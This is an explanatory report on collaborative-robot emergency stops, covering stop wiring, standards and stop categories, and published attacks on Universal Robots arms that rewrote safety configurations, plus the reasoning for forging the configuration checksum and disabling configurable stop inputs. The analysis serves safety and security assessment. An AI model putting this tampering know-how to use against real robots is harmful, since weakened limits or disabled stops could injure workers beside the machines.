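# Emergency stops on collaborative robots: remote attacks and whether a mandatory shutdown button is enough

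## How a robot's emergency stop works

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot meant to share a workspace with people, without a fence around it. Most cobots are jointed arms that factories and workshops mount on a bench or a cart to load machines, drive screws, weld or pack boxes beside a human worker. Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, has sold more than 100,000 of them since 2008, according to its *Safety FAQ*.

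A collaborative robot arm normally has a red emergency-stop button, usually on the teach pendant, the handheld panel used to program and run the robot. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to prevent or reduce harm, and the stop lasts until someone manually resets it. Lawmakers have begun to ask for "kill switches" on robots, a political term that can mean this button or a shutdown command sent over a radio link or network. Researchers have shown that on some robots, an intruder on the network can change or disable the safety functions that a stop depends on. The protection a mandatory button provides therefore depends on what connects it to the motors.

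### Limits in place of a fence

A conventional industrial robot is fast and strong and cannot detect people, so its owner puts it in a cage with a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. A cobot works without a cage, so either its touch must be harmless or it must slow down or stop before anyone comes within reach.

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes four ways of working that the international guidance for cobots recommends. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only with a force and pressure that the body can take; the guidance includes a table of pain thresholds for different parts of the body. Under speed and separation monitoring, scanners or cameras measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows as that distance shrinks. A monitored stop keeps the arm still, with its motors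 powered, while someone is in the shared area. In hand-guided operation, the arm moves only when a person leads it. Universal Robots certifies its arms for the monitored stop and for power and force limiting, and customers can add a laser scanner to use speed and separation monitoring as well.

The integrator, the company that installs a robot for a particular task, assesses the risks and chooses limits on the arm's speed and force. Customers who install the robot themselves do this instead. The limits are entered into the safety configuration, the stored settings that also define what each safety input does. An arm that moves slowly and with little force can still hold a knife or a hot workpiece, and Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, point out that the tool, the load or the process is often more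 dangerous than the robot. They also report that many manufacturers found the guidance inadequate and went back to using barriers or having people and robots work at different times, which gives up much of the purpose of a cobot.

Gleirscher and Calinescu sort safety measures by the point in an accident at which they act. Fences, verified safety controllers and IT security belong to the first stage, which aims to prevent hazards from arising. The emergency stop belongs to the last stage, which aims to make an accident already under way less severe. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), likewise classes them as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use them as a substitute for other safeguards.

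Gleirscher and Calinescu studied a spot-welding cell at a British company and rebuilt it in a laboratory. In this cell, several protective steps should happen automatically before anyone needs to press the emergency stop button. An operator hands workpieces to a robot arm across a shared bench. If both use the bench at once, the arm must go into a monitored stop and may resume after the operator has left. If the operator walks into the area around the welder, the welder must switch off and the arm must adapt its speed to its distance from the operator. If the operator gets close to the welding spot, the arm must stop too, and someone must perform a reset before work continues.

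### From the button to the brakes

ISO divides the equipment behind an emergency stop into input, processing and output. On a typical cobot, the input is the button, a safety controller does the processing, and the output is the set of circuits that stop the motors from producing force.

An emergency stop button has two electrical contacts behind its red cap. They are "normally closed", meaning that the metal parts of each contact touch and let a small current flow until someone presses the cap. Pressing it separates the parts of both contacts. In a properly built button, the plunger forces them apart directly, without relying on a spring, so contacts that have stuck together slightly still separate. A latch then holds the cap down. These buttons have their own standard, IEC 60947-5-5. Its newest edition from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2026), covers only devices with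 such a mechanical latch, which excludes buttons that spring back when released.

Each contact has its own circuit, or channel, leading to the safety controller, a certified computer that reads buttons and sensors and removes motor power. It is separate from the computer that plans the robot's movements. The controller lets the robot move only while current flows in both channels, and stops it if either loses current. A cut wire, a pulled plug or a dead power supply therefore stops the robot, because each interrupts the current just as pressing the button does. If pressing the button completed a circuit instead, a broken cable would disable the button, and nobody would find out until they needed it. The drawback of the safer design is that a fault such as a loose connector occasionally stops the robot unnecessarily.

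This principle can fail if something crushes the cable and two wires touch, because current may then keep flowing around a contact that the button has opened. The second channel covers this case. If only one channel drops out, the controller still stops the robot, records a fault and blocks any reset until somebody repairs the fault. Many controllers also send short test pulses down each channel at different moments, so that a pulse appearing in the wrong channel reveals a short circuit before anyone presses the button.

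Inside the controller the doubling continues. Universal Robots builds its arms to what the standards call category 3, an architecture in which two independent channels monitor each other so that a single fault cannot remove the safety function. (These architecture categories have nothing to do with the stop categories below, although both carry numbers.)

The controller then has to stop the motors from producing force. A motor in a robot joint turns because an electronic drive switches current through its windings in a rapid, exact sequence. The drive's safe torque off function blocks this switching, so that no energy that could turn the motor reaches it. The drive itself may stay powered, with its lights on and its memory intact. It may run only while a voltage is present on its safety inputs, so here too the loss of a signal triggers a stop. The drive manufacturer SEW-EURODRIVE requires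 in its *General information* that a safety controller or an external safety relay supply that voltage, so that the drive cannot restart on its own.

An arm without motor force would sag under its own weight and that of anything it was carrying. Most arms therefore have brakes that springs push shut and electricity holds open. When the power goes off, the springs close the brakes and the arm stays still and stiff. This is usually desirable, but a person caught between the arm and a table may then need help to get free. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not impair other protective functions, and the first example it lists is the release of trapped people.

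The last step is the reset. Under the same standard, the stop must persist until a person deliberately releases the button, typically by twisting or pulling it. Until then, no start command may have any effect on the stopped machinery. Releasing the button must not start the machine, only allow someone to start it with a separate command. The operating instructions must tell people to inspect the machine before they reset it.

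Under the standard, an operator must also be able to press the button without thinking about the consequences, so the designer has to make sure in advance that stopping is safe. Each button should stop the whole machine, unless that would create a hazard or needlessly disrupt production. In a cobot cell, the "machine" may include a welder, a conveyor and a gripper that the robot's manufacturer never saw, so the integrator has to work out how to meet this second requirement. Universal Robots provides a safety output that passes an emergency stop on to other equipment, but the integrator has to connect it.

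### Stop categories

"Stop" can mean several things to a motor. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three.

| Stop category | What happens | Matching drive function | Permitted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes at once | Safe torque off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power | Safe stop 1 | Yes |
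| 2 | The motors brake the machine and stay powered | Safe stop 2 | No |

SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches the first two rows to the drive functions. In the standard's wording, which Schneider Electric reproduces, category 0 is an "uncontrolled" stop and category 1 a "controlled" one. The terms describe the motors, which no longer help slow the machine in an uncontrolled stop. The machine then coasts or relies on its mechanical brakes alone, and an arm may leave its programmed path before it stops. Cutting the power at once is therefore not always the fastest way to stop a machine, since a heavy spinning wheel stops much sooner if its motor brakes it.

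The risk assessment determines whether to use a category 0 or category 1 stop. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, an explainer in the trade magazine Control Design, gives the example of a cold mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. A category 1 stop can release the tension gradually, while a sudden loss of power would leave the sheet taut and liable to break. For a fire, the article recommends category 0 because people have to get out at once.

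Category 2 is useful for routine pauses because the drive holds its position exactly and the machine can resume at once. It is not allowed for emergency stops because the motor stays powered and only the control electronics keep it still, so a fault or a wrong command could make it move. Readers of manufacturers' summaries may think it is allowed. Schneider Electric lists all three categories on a page about the emergency stop standard, but the sentence it quotes is about stop functions of every kind.

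The emergency stop on Universal Robots' arms is a category 1 stop, which brings the arm to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. If the safety system detects that the arm has exceeded a limit or that the system itself has a fault, it triggers a category 1 or category 0 stop. In both cases the arm loses drive power, which Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* defines as the safe state.

### Protective stops, enabling switches and the power button

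The most common stop on a cobot is a protective stop, which the safety system triggers itself, for example when a scanner detects a person or when the arm meets more resistance than its force limit allows. When an external device triggers the stop, Universal Robots calls it a "safeguard stop" and runs it as category 2, so the arm stays powered while it waits. It can resume when the person leaves, and the integrator chooses whether it does so automatically or after a manual reset. The arm never resumes by itself after an emergency stop. Universal Robots advises against using the red emergency stop button as part of a daily routine.

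People in the field use "emergency stop" and "protective stop" interchangeably. Gleirscher and Calinescu write that the sensors in the British welding cell trigger an "emergency stop" when a person approaches, but this report calls that a protective stop because no human action is involved. The difference matters for regulation because a rule requiring an emergency-stop button does not improve the sensors, which stop the robot when the person in danger is looking the other way.

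Unlike a stop button, an enabling switch permits movement only while somebody holds it. It usually has three positions: released, squeezed to the middle, and squeezed hard. The robot can move only in the middle position. Squeezing hard stops it because some people clench when startled instead of letting go. The switch is on the teach pendant and protects a person who works close to the arm while programming it. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues treat "dead man's control" as another name for the emergency-stop button, but the name fits the enabling switch better, because letting go of the switch stops the robot, whereas a stop button has to be pressed.

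Ordinary power-off is meant for the end of the working day. The power button on a pendant starts an orderly shutdown of the robot's computer, which takes time and depends on the software. The main switch on the cabinet cuts the supply, and a technician should switch it off and lock it before reaching into the mechanism. An emergency stop is not a substitute, because under ISO 13850 it does not count as protection against an unexpected start, and parts of the electronics can still carry dangerous voltage after a stop by safe torque off.

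### How far the arm moves before it stops

Every emergency stop takes time, most of which usually passes before someone presses the button. Suppose the tool at the end of an arm is moving towards someone at 1 metre per second. A colleague needs 1.0 second to notice, reach the button and press it. The safety controller needs 0.1 second to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate to a stop in 0.3 second. For the first 1.1 seconds the tool keeps moving at 1 metre per second and covers 1.10 metres. Its average speed while braking is half that, so it covers another 0.15 metre, for a total of 1.25 metres.

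At 0.25 metre per second, with the same delay and braking time, the tool travels 0.275 metre before braking and 0.0375 metre during it, or about 0.31 metre in total. The true figure would be a little lower, because a slower arm also brakes in less time. Cutting the speed to a quarter cuts the distance to a quarter and the kinetic energy, which grows with the square of the speed, to a sixteenth. If the stop comes too late to prevent a collision, the blow therefore does far less damage.

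The times are invented but plausible. At the higher speed, the tool travels one metre of the 1.25 metres while the person reacts. A controller that reacted instantly would save 10 centimetres. A protective stop, which doesn't wait for a person to react, would let the tool travel about 0.25 metre at that speed, plus the distance it moves before the sensor detects someone. A cobot often works less than a metre from its operator, so at the higher speed the button would stop the arm too late if it were moving straight at that person. It could still shorten the time that the arm presses on them, or prevent a second blow.

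Lowering the robot's speed therefore protects a bystander more than improving the button does. The speed limit is a number in the safety configuration. On Universal Robots' arms, the configuration also sets limits on force, power and momentum, and the maximum time and distance the arm may take to stop. Someone who raised these limits without permission would make the robot more dangerous, even though the emergency stop button would still work.

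### Three designs, and what software can change in each

A red button looks much the same on every machine. What an intruder could do about it depends on the design behind it.

In a hard-wired stop, the button cuts motor power through fixed circuits that software cannot change. The classic component is the safety relay, which has no program. When either of the two channels from the button loses current, the relay's contacts open and the drive loses the voltage on its safety inputs. Changing that behaviour requires someone to work on the hardware at the cabinet. An intruder who has taken over the robot's main computer can therefore command any movement the motors can make until someone presses the button.

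Even this hard-wired design has a weakness if it performs a category 1 stop. In the simplest version, pressing the button starts a timer and orders the drive to brake, and safe torque off follows when the timer runs out. The ordinary drive control does the braking, so if it has failed or is under an intruder's control, the arm may keep moving until the delay ends. With a delay of half a second and a speed of 1 metre per second, the arm would travel half a metre. The power is still cut after the delay, and no network message can prevent that. The larger drawback of a purely hard-wired stop is that a relay can only cut power. Cobots also depend on functions it cannot provide, such as enforcing a lower speed limit when a person is near than when the room is empty.

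Modern cobots therefore generally use a configurable safety controller. The button still has two channels and the controller is still a separate device, but stored settings determine much of what it does. Universal Robots lists the emergency stop and the safeguard stop as always active. Joint limits, speeds, forces and the virtual walls around the workspace are adjustable, with separate values for normal and reduced operation, and sixteen configurable safety inputs and outputs can take on different roles. The company states that the "fundamental collaborative safety" of its robots cannot be disabled, but also that users can configure, deactivate or mute certain functions within what the standards permit. Both statements can be true when customers use the menus as intended, but researchers have also reached the safety settings of these arms over the network.

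Some safety controllers, called safety PLCs (programmable logic controllers), are fully programmable. In these, a program cuts the power when the button is pressed, so anyone who can load a new program can remove that function. Researchers have shown this on a mobile robot from the manufacturer MiR, and the attackers behind the Triton malware targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in 2017. The exposure of a configurable stop depends on how its settings are protected. There may be a password, a check that the stored values are the approved ones, a physical key switch that someone must turn in person, or almost no protection.

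In the third design, the robot's ordinary software handles the stop. A stop symbol on a touchscreen, a button in a phone app and a command from a fleet-management server usually work this way. The computer that plans the arm's movements receives the request and stops the arm. When the software is working normally, the user would notice no difference from the other designs. But the stop fails if the program hangs, and an intruder who controls the computer can make it ignore the request or report a stop that never happened. Such a function is a convenience, and a manufacturer cannot present it as an emergency stop under the standards above.

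A remote stop, meaning a stop or shutdown command sent over a radio link or network, can belong to the second design or the third. Universal Robots, for example, supports PROFIsafe, a protocol that carries safety signals over an ordinary factory network, so that a safety PLC elsewhere in the plant can stop the arm. In systems of this kind, the receiver must receive a valid message at short intervals and stops the machine when one fails to arrive, just as it would if a wire were cut. An ordinary shutdown command stops the machine only if it arrives, so anyone who can block the network can prevent the stop.

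How a robot stops depends on the wiring of the installation as well as on the product. In *Safety Wiring*, a question on robot manufacturer ABB's user forum, an installer describes a controller with separate two-channel connections for the emergency stop and the protective stop. The installer had been told to wire a safety relay to the protective stop, also had a safety PLC to connect, and could not work out from the manual how the terminals went together. One forum post is weak evidence about installers in general, but it illustrates that the same external device can cause a different kind of stop depending on which terminals it is wired to. An inspector who looks only for a red button would not see which terminals were used.

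### Performance levels and the failures they count

Under the standard ISO 13849-1, engineers grade a safety function by how rarely faults cause a dangerous failure, meaning that the function would not act when needed. The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e, with e the strictest. Universal Robots' safety functions have level d, which allows a probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million per hour.

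A fleet of 10,000 robots, each running 2,000 hours a year, runs for 20 million hours a year in total. At level d, one would expect between 2 and 20 dangerous failures of a given safety function across the fleet each year. The *Safety Functions Table* specifies a rate below 1.8 in 10 million per hour for each function, or fewer than 3.6 failures a year for the same fleet. Few of these failures would hurt anybody, because someone would have to need the stop on the affected robot before the controller's self-checks or a routine test of the button revealed the fault.

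These rates are calculated from the design and its components, and they cover only the robot's own part of the chain. An integrator who connects an external button or scanner has to add that device's failure rate to the robot's, because an unreliable scanner makes the whole system unreliable even if the robot is at level d.

More importantly for the question of attacks, the calculation assumes that parts fail at random and mostly one at a time. That is fair for accidental faults, and it explains why two channels are much safer than one, since both are unlikely to fail in the same hour. The assumption doesn't hold for deliberate interference. If someone changes a speed limit in the safety configuration, both channels will enforce the new value and their results will match. Random faults might affect perhaps a handful of the 10,000 robots over a year, but a flaw in their shared software could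 expose all of them at once. Many robots are on networks that outsiders can't easily reach, so 10,000 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and level d doesn't indicate how many would actually be exposed.

Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues trace the gap to safety and security professionals using the word "risk" differently. In safety work, risk is the likelihood of a hazard times its severity. In security work, it is the threat and its access multiplied by the damage, which may be injury, lost business or leaked data. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of a worn contact by testing thousands of contacts, but no comparable test exists for the likelihood that somebody will want to attack a robot. That likelihood can also rise suddenly when a method of attack becomes public. The same chapter notes that the two professions' standards developed largely in isolation. That has begun to change,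 as the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard and the new European machinery law both call for manufacturers to consider tampering.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the designer meant to prevent, such as changing a setting without the password. A known flaw usually receives a CVE number, made up of a year and a serial number, in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Manufacturers, factories and researchers can use this number to confirm that they are talking about the same flaw. A flaw can have a CVE number even if nobody has exploited it, and a product with no CVE numbers may still have flaws that nobody has looked for or reported.

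Most entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in which 9 and above is critical. The score is higher if an attacker can work over a network, needs no password and does not rely on a user's mistake. It also rises with the damage to the secrecy, correctness and availability of data and systems. The basic score does not count bodily injury. The latest version of the system adds an optional marker for human safety, but the marker does not change that score. A flaw that exposes customer files can therefore score higher than one that lets a person standing at the cabinet raise an arm's speed limit. Anyone using the score to assess a robot also needs to know which part of the stop chain the flaw reaches.

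## Universal Robots arms: network flaws and the safety settings, 2017 to 2026

In August 2017, Lucas Apa of the Seattle security firm IOActive published an attack that changed the safety configuration of Universal Robots' arms over a network. Apa wrote in *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017) that the attack altered the arm's safety limits and disabled its "emergency buttons". There is good evidence that it altered the limits, but the claim about the buttons goes further than the evidence and probably holds only for extra buttons that an integrator has wired in a particular way.

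### Six flaws and a simulator

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reported that Apa and Cesar Cerrudo, IOActive's chief technology officer, had found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots from six manufacturers. They told the manufacturers in January 2017, published a summary without technical details soon afterwards, and released the details on 22 August. Universal Robots had released new software in May, but it still contained all the flaws the two researchers had reported in its arms. Rethink Robotics, the other cobot manufacturer in the study, appeared to have fixed its main problems in February, although according to Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* the researchers had not tested its new software.

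The attack applied to the UR3, UR5 and UR10, three sizes of the same arm. Some network services on the robot's main computer accepted commands without a password from anyone who could reach them. One service, which exchanges data with other factory machines, copied incoming data into a fixed space in memory without checking that it fitted, a flaw called a buffer overflow. An overlong message could overwrite the neighbouring memory and make the computer run instructions chosen by the sender. Apa used this flaw to take full control of the operating system, which let him replace the safety configuration. Another service without a password then let him move the joints at any speed he chose. He counts six vulnerabilities, but the six items he lists are steps in the attack, and one is a restart, so the count is imprecise.

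On the written evidence, Apa's attack ran in simulation. He developed it on the simulator that Universal Robots supplies to its customers, which runs the real control program from the robot's software, and he names no physical arm in his account of the set-up. Readers of the press coverage could easily picture a physical arm, because Dark Reading and other outlets closely repeated his statement that the "cobot arm swings wildly about" in the accompanying video.

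Using a simulator doesn't weaken the network findings much. The program with the buffer overflow was the same one that runs on real arms, so a real arm with the same software would have had the same flaw. But a simulator on an ordinary computer has no motors, brakes or wired buttons, and at best a software stand-in for the safety controller. The demonstration therefore could not show how a real safety controller reacts to a forged configuration, or what the arm does when somebody presses the button during the attack.

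Apa also wrote that an arm of this kind can fracture a skull even at low speed, a claim he took from a study of the UR5 by a robotics laboratory at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal. The claim concerns the arm's strength without its limits, and IOActive did not measure any impacts itself.

### Why commands failed where control of the computer succeeded

Universal Robots had kept ordinary network commands from changing the arm's safety settings, as Cerrudo and Apa (2017) confirmed in *Hacking Robots Before Skynet*. Apa also found that a stranger could use the data-exchange service to alter parts of the robot's state, but not the safety settings.

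The approved way to change the safety settings is through the touchscreen on the teach pendant. According to Universal Robots' *UR3 User Manual* (2017), someone first enters a safety password, and the arm loses power as soon as the settings unlock. The person then enters new values, reviews and confirms a list of the changes, and has to power the arm on again by hand. The company considers applying the right settings equivalent to bolting the robot into place, and it makes the integrator responsible for keeping unauthorised people away from them.

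However, only the touchscreen program enforces these precautions, and it saves the resulting settings in a file on the same computer that runs the network services. An intruder who controls the operating system can rewrite that file directly, without opening the password-protected menu. After a restart, the control program loads the new values as if the integrator had approved them.

Later work on a physical arm supports part of this. Chan, Chow and Tang (2022), in *Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots*, ran most of their experiments on the simulator and then verified the results on a UR3 with software versions 3.5.1 and 3.5.4. They found that someone who controlled the operating system could replace or remove the safety password, and the menus then accepted any change to the safety settings. Unlike IOActive, they got in through the process for installing software updates,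 which did not check properly who had made an update. They needed access to the robot's touchscreen or USB port to start it. They also report that a suitable screwdriver opens the cabinet lock, so the lock would not have stopped many people.

Chan and colleagues add to IOActive's result by showing that on real hardware, too, whoever controls the operating system also controls who may change the safety settings. They did not report driving the arm beyond its former limits or pressing the emergency stop afterwards.

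An intruder could make an arm dangerous using only values that its settings menu accepts. On a UR3, the menu allows force limits from 50 to 250 newtons and power limits from 80 to 1,000 watts. Raising both limits from the lowest value to the highest lets the arm push five times as hard and do work at more than twelve times the rate. An integrator could have chosen the same values for a robot far from any people.

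### The checksum in the corner of the screen

Operators can notice changes to the safety configuration by looking at the top right corner of the Universal Robots touchscreen. It shows a checksum, a short code that the software calculates from all the safety settings and that should change if any of them does. The company asks integrators to add a sentence to the operators' manual telling people to check that the configuration is as expected before they work near the robot, for example by looking at this code. According to Apa, integrators commonly write the approved code on the hardware so that anyone can compare it with the one on the screen.

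A simplified checksum shows the weakness. Suppose there were only two settings and the code were the last two digits of their sum. A speed limit of 250 millimetres per second and a force limit of 100 newtons add up to 350, which gives the code 50. If someone changes only the speed limit to 1,000, the sum is 1,100 and the code becomes 00, so the operator notices. If they also raise the force limit to 250, the sum is 1,250 and the code is 50 again. The code then matches the note on the cabinet, even though the arm may now move four times as fast and push two and a half times as hard.

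The real calculation is a cyclic redundancy check, a checksum designed to catch accidental errors, such as a digit that flips in storage. It catches them much better than a simple sum does, but it can be forged for the same two reasons. There are far more configurations than codes, so many configurations share each code. The calculation also contains no secret, so anyone who knows the method can work out which changes leave the code unchanged. Apa reconstructed the method from the robot's software.

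Apa did not forge the checksum in his demonstration. In the video, the number in the corner of the screen changes along with the settings, so an operator who compared it with the note on the cabinet would have caught the attack. Apa wrote that keeping the old number would have been "possible and easy". He did not test this claim, but his argument for it is sound for this type of checksum. An intruder in full control of the computer might not need a forged configuration, because the same computer draws the number on the screen.

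Even an accurate checksum reveals a change only if someone checks it. An operator who checks it at the start of a shift will miss a change made an hour later, unless the restart makes them suspicious.

A digital signature would be a better safeguard. The person who approves the settings would sign them with a secret key, and the robot would hold only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An intruder would therefore find nothing on the robot that could be used to forge a signature. Chan and colleagues recommend such signatures for software updates. Using them for safety settings would be less convenient, because the manufacturer can sign an update once for every customer, while integrators change settings on site and would each need their own key, stored somewhere other than the robot.

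### Which buttons the settings could reach

In his short explanation of how the attack affected "emergency buttons", Apa wrote that buttons and sensors send a signal to the robot's safety inputs, which switches the safety system to "reduced" mode. Universal Robots' manual contains a very similar sentence, but it describes only one input, called Reduced Mode, which lowers the limits on speed and force while the arm keeps working. The 2017 manual lists the emergency stop separately. Universal Robots adds in its current manual that reduced mode is not a safety function, only a change in the limits that other safety functions enforce.

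The manual also distinguishes inputs with a fixed purpose from inputs that get their purpose from the safety configuration:

| Safety input on the 2017 arms | Purpose set by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-stop button on the teach pendant | Fixed | Category 1 stop |
| Terminals for extra emergency-stop buttons | Fixed | Category 1 stop |
| Terminals for scanners, gates and similar devices | Fixed | Category 2 stop |
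| Emergency stop shared with other machines | Safety configuration | Category 1 stop |
| Reset after a protective stop | Safety configuration | Lets the arm move again |
| Reduced mode | Safety configuration | Switches to lower limits |
| Three-position enabling switch | Safety configuration | Category 2 stop unless someone holds it correctly, during programming |

An intruder who rewrites the configuration could disable any input whose function is assigned there. For some installations, this makes Apa's claim literally true. When two machines share an emergency stop, the integrator has to use the configurable terminals, because two robots connected through the fixed ones would each wait for the other to leave the stopped state. If an intruder deleted the shared stop from the configuration of an arm that loads a milling machine, a worker who pressed the button on the mill would stop the mill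 but not the arm.

Deleting the reset input would create a less obvious danger, because an arm that used to wait for a manual reset after a protective stop would then resume automatically. Universal Robots warns against automatic resumption where the all-clear signal can return while a person is still inside the guarded area, for example after they walk through a gate and close it behind them.

The button on the teach pendant, by contrast, has a fixed purpose, with no option in the configuration menu to change it. According to the manual, a separate safety processor detects the stop. IOActive reports no test in which someone pressed this button after the attack and the arm failed to stop, and the manual suggests that it would have stopped.

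The manual does not prove this, however, because it describes how the robot behaves in normal use, not when an intruder already controls the main computer. Chan and colleagues found that the update files for these arms also contain new firmware (built-in software) for the joints. A forged update might therefore alter software at a lower level than the settings. None of these studies tested this. A test would require installing a modified update on a physical arm and pressing the emergency stop button.

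Altered settings could also leave a working emergency stop with a weaker guarantee than the integrator had planned for. During a category 1 stop, the safety system checks that braking begins within 24 milliseconds, and that each joint's speed then stays below a maximum that falls steadily from the joint's speed limit to zero over the next half second. If a joint is too fast, the system cuts the power at once. The speed limit is part of the safety configuration. With a limit of 60 degrees per second, a joint can turn by at most about 16 degrees without triggering the power cut. With a limit of 180 degrees per second, the top speed of the UR3's larger joints, it can turn by about 49 degrees. At the end of an outstretched UR3, half a metre from the base, those angles amount to 14 and 43 centimetres of movement. These figures, calculated from the manual, are the most that the check would allow,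 and an arm that brakes normally may stop sooner.

Universal Robots could have settled the question about the emergency stop buttons in 2017 but did not. Its spokesman Thomas Stensbol told Bloomberg, in a report Fortune published as *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017), that the company knew of IOActive's findings, monitored "any potential vulnerability" and put its products through "rigorous safety certification". Douglas Peterson, a general manager, gave Dark Reading almost the same statement. Neither man disputed that the attack worked or mentioned the emergency stop. Certification was also a weak answer, because performance levels cover only random faults.

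### From open services to switches and patches

In 2018, the US cybersecurity agency now called CISA published *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, an advisory on two flaws in the same generation of controllers. Researchers from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro had reported the flaws. Fixed login details built into the software could help an attacker reset the controller's passwords. Some network services would also run any robot program that anyone sent them. CISA scored this second flaw at 9.8 out of 10 and credited Cerrudo and Apa with disclosing it first.

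There, Universal Robots advised customers to let only trusted people near the control box and pendant, connect the robot to a network only if its job requires this, keep it off the internet, and make its part of the network as small as possible. CISA listed no software patch. The advice is sensible for any factory, but anyone who got onto the robot's network could still exploit the flaws.

*Industrial robot ransomware* (2019) tested a UR3 and found several of the previously reported flaws still open. According to *Robot Hacking Manual (RHM)* (2022), the flaws IOActive had reported, including the buffer overflow, still affected most of the manufacturer's robots as of 2021. Both works criticise Universal Robots sharply, and their authors had an interest in showing that robot security was poor, so independent confirmation of "most" would be useful. Still, their account fits the 2018 advisory,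 in which the manufacturer offered no fix.

Part of the difficulty was that customers used open network services to connect other machines to the arm and control it remotely. Requiring a password on every connection would have disrupted existing installations. On the later e-Series arms, which run PolyScope 5 software, the owner can turn off individual services and restrict access to trusted computers or a trusted part of the network. Turning off unneeded services leaves an attacker fewer services to target, but any service the factory needs is still as exposed as before to every trusted computer.

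The arms' safety features have changed less than one might expect. Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual*, for one of the e-Series arms, still has a chapter on a password-protected software safety configuration. The current arms can also limit the time and distance a stop may take, which were not among the limits in the 2017 manual. These limits improve on a check that depends only on the joint speed limit, although they are also set in the configuration. The emergency stop is still wired on the same principle. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, which covers the newer PolyScope X, a cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit still triggers a category 0 stop.

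In both generations, a person normally enters the safety controller's settings through software on the main computer. Because the controller is separate hardware, an intrusion on the main computer does not directly switch off the safety functions, but the separation does not establish whether the integrator or somebody else entered new limits. Chan and colleagues showed that the password on the older arms did little to establish this either. Their finding does not necessarily apply to the e-Series, and the manufacturer could publish a test to reassure its customers.

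### CVE-2026-8153

In May 2026, Universal Robots disclosed another serious flaw, this time with a patch. Vera Mens of Team82, the research group of the industrial security company Claroty, had found and reported it, and CISA helped coordinate the disclosure. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 and urges all customers to install PolyScope 5.25.1, which fixes it. The company handled this disclosure clearly better than the one in 2017, when the technical details came out seven months after the report and the flaws were still unfixed. It now also asks outsiders to report vulnerabilities and safety concerns through a central platform, described in its *Coordinated Disclosure*.

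The flaw is a command injection in the Dashboard Server, one of the services through which other computers can communicate with the robot. The service passed text it received to the operating system without removing anything the system would treat as a command, so anyone who could reach the service could run commands on the robot's main computer without a password. All versions of PolyScope 5 before 5.25.1 are affected. An early version of the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail*, listed 5.21.1 as the first safe version, so an owner running a release between the two could have wrongly concluded that no update was needed.

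An attack works only if the Dashboard Server is turned on and the attacker can reach it. Universal Robots says its robots are not meant to be accessible from the internet and that a company firewall typically blocks such connections, but it acknowledges that an attack can come from inside the local network. For customers who cannot update immediately, it recommends putting a firewall between the robots and the business network, turning the server off if nobody uses it, and otherwise limiting access to trusted computers.

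Mens was less reassured by the firewall. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, she agreed that factory networks are generally not open to the public, but said they are often "flat", meaning that nothing separates the devices on them from each other. An attacker who gets into one machine, perhaps through an email that an office worker opens, could then reach the robots. She said getting in "may not be difficult", and warned that an intruder might take over a whole fleet of cobots and the equipment around them.

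The two accounts agree on the facts and differ mainly on how far a typical factory's network can be trusted. Neither includes a count of arms with the service turned on or of factories with flat networks. The score of 9.8 does not help decide between them, because it describes what happens once an attacker can reach the service. Mens's experience of industrial networks makes her view the safer one to plan with. A factory that has followed the 2018 advice and kept its robots on a small, separate network is at much less risk from this flaw than the score suggests.

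There was no sign of attacks when the flaw became public. Universal Robots wrote that CISA had received no reports of public exploitation, and CISA's own assessment of 8 May, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), lists exploitation as "none". CISA also judged that attackers could automate the exploit, so a single program could attack every arm at a company with many identical ones.

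Neither Universal Robots nor Mens reported any effect on the safety functions. The advisory describes the consequences for data, software and availability, and does not mention the safety configuration or the emergency stop. When Mens said that control of a single cobot "may pose hazards to humans", she was describing a possible consequence, not a test result. An intruder who used the flaw would have gained control of the operating system, as Apa did with the buffer overflow in 2017. On the older arms, the safety settings were open to anyone with that control. The 2026 disclosure does not establish whether the same is true of arms running PolyScope 5.

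## A MiR mobile robot and the Triton attack: reprogrammed safety controllers

The main emergency-stop button on Universal Robots' arms has a fixed purpose, but on a machine with a safety PLC, the button's effect depends on a program that an intruder may be able to replace. In 2019, Austrian researchers reported replacing the safety program of a transport robot from the Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). In 2017, intruders used malware now known as Triton to tamper with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. That attack involved no robot, but it shows that real attackers have targeted safety controllers.

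### How a MiR robot protects the people around it

A MiR robot is a low, wheeled platform that carries goods through factories, warehouses and hospitals and steers itself around obstacles. It has no arm, but it counts as a collaborative robot because it shares corridors with people. The Austrian researchers worked on a MiR100, which carries 100 kilograms. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) gives the load as up to 250 kilograms, which is the capacity of a later model, the MiR250.

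Laser scanners on the robot report to a safety PLC, which cuts power to the motors if an object comes too close. According to MiR's *Safety functions overview*, which covers the MiR250, the PLC monitors a protective field, an area around the robot that changes with the robot's speed. When a person or object enters the field, the robot stops within it, provided that the load and the floor's grip are within the specified limits. This is a protective stop, and the robot drives on by itself once the field has been clear for two seconds.

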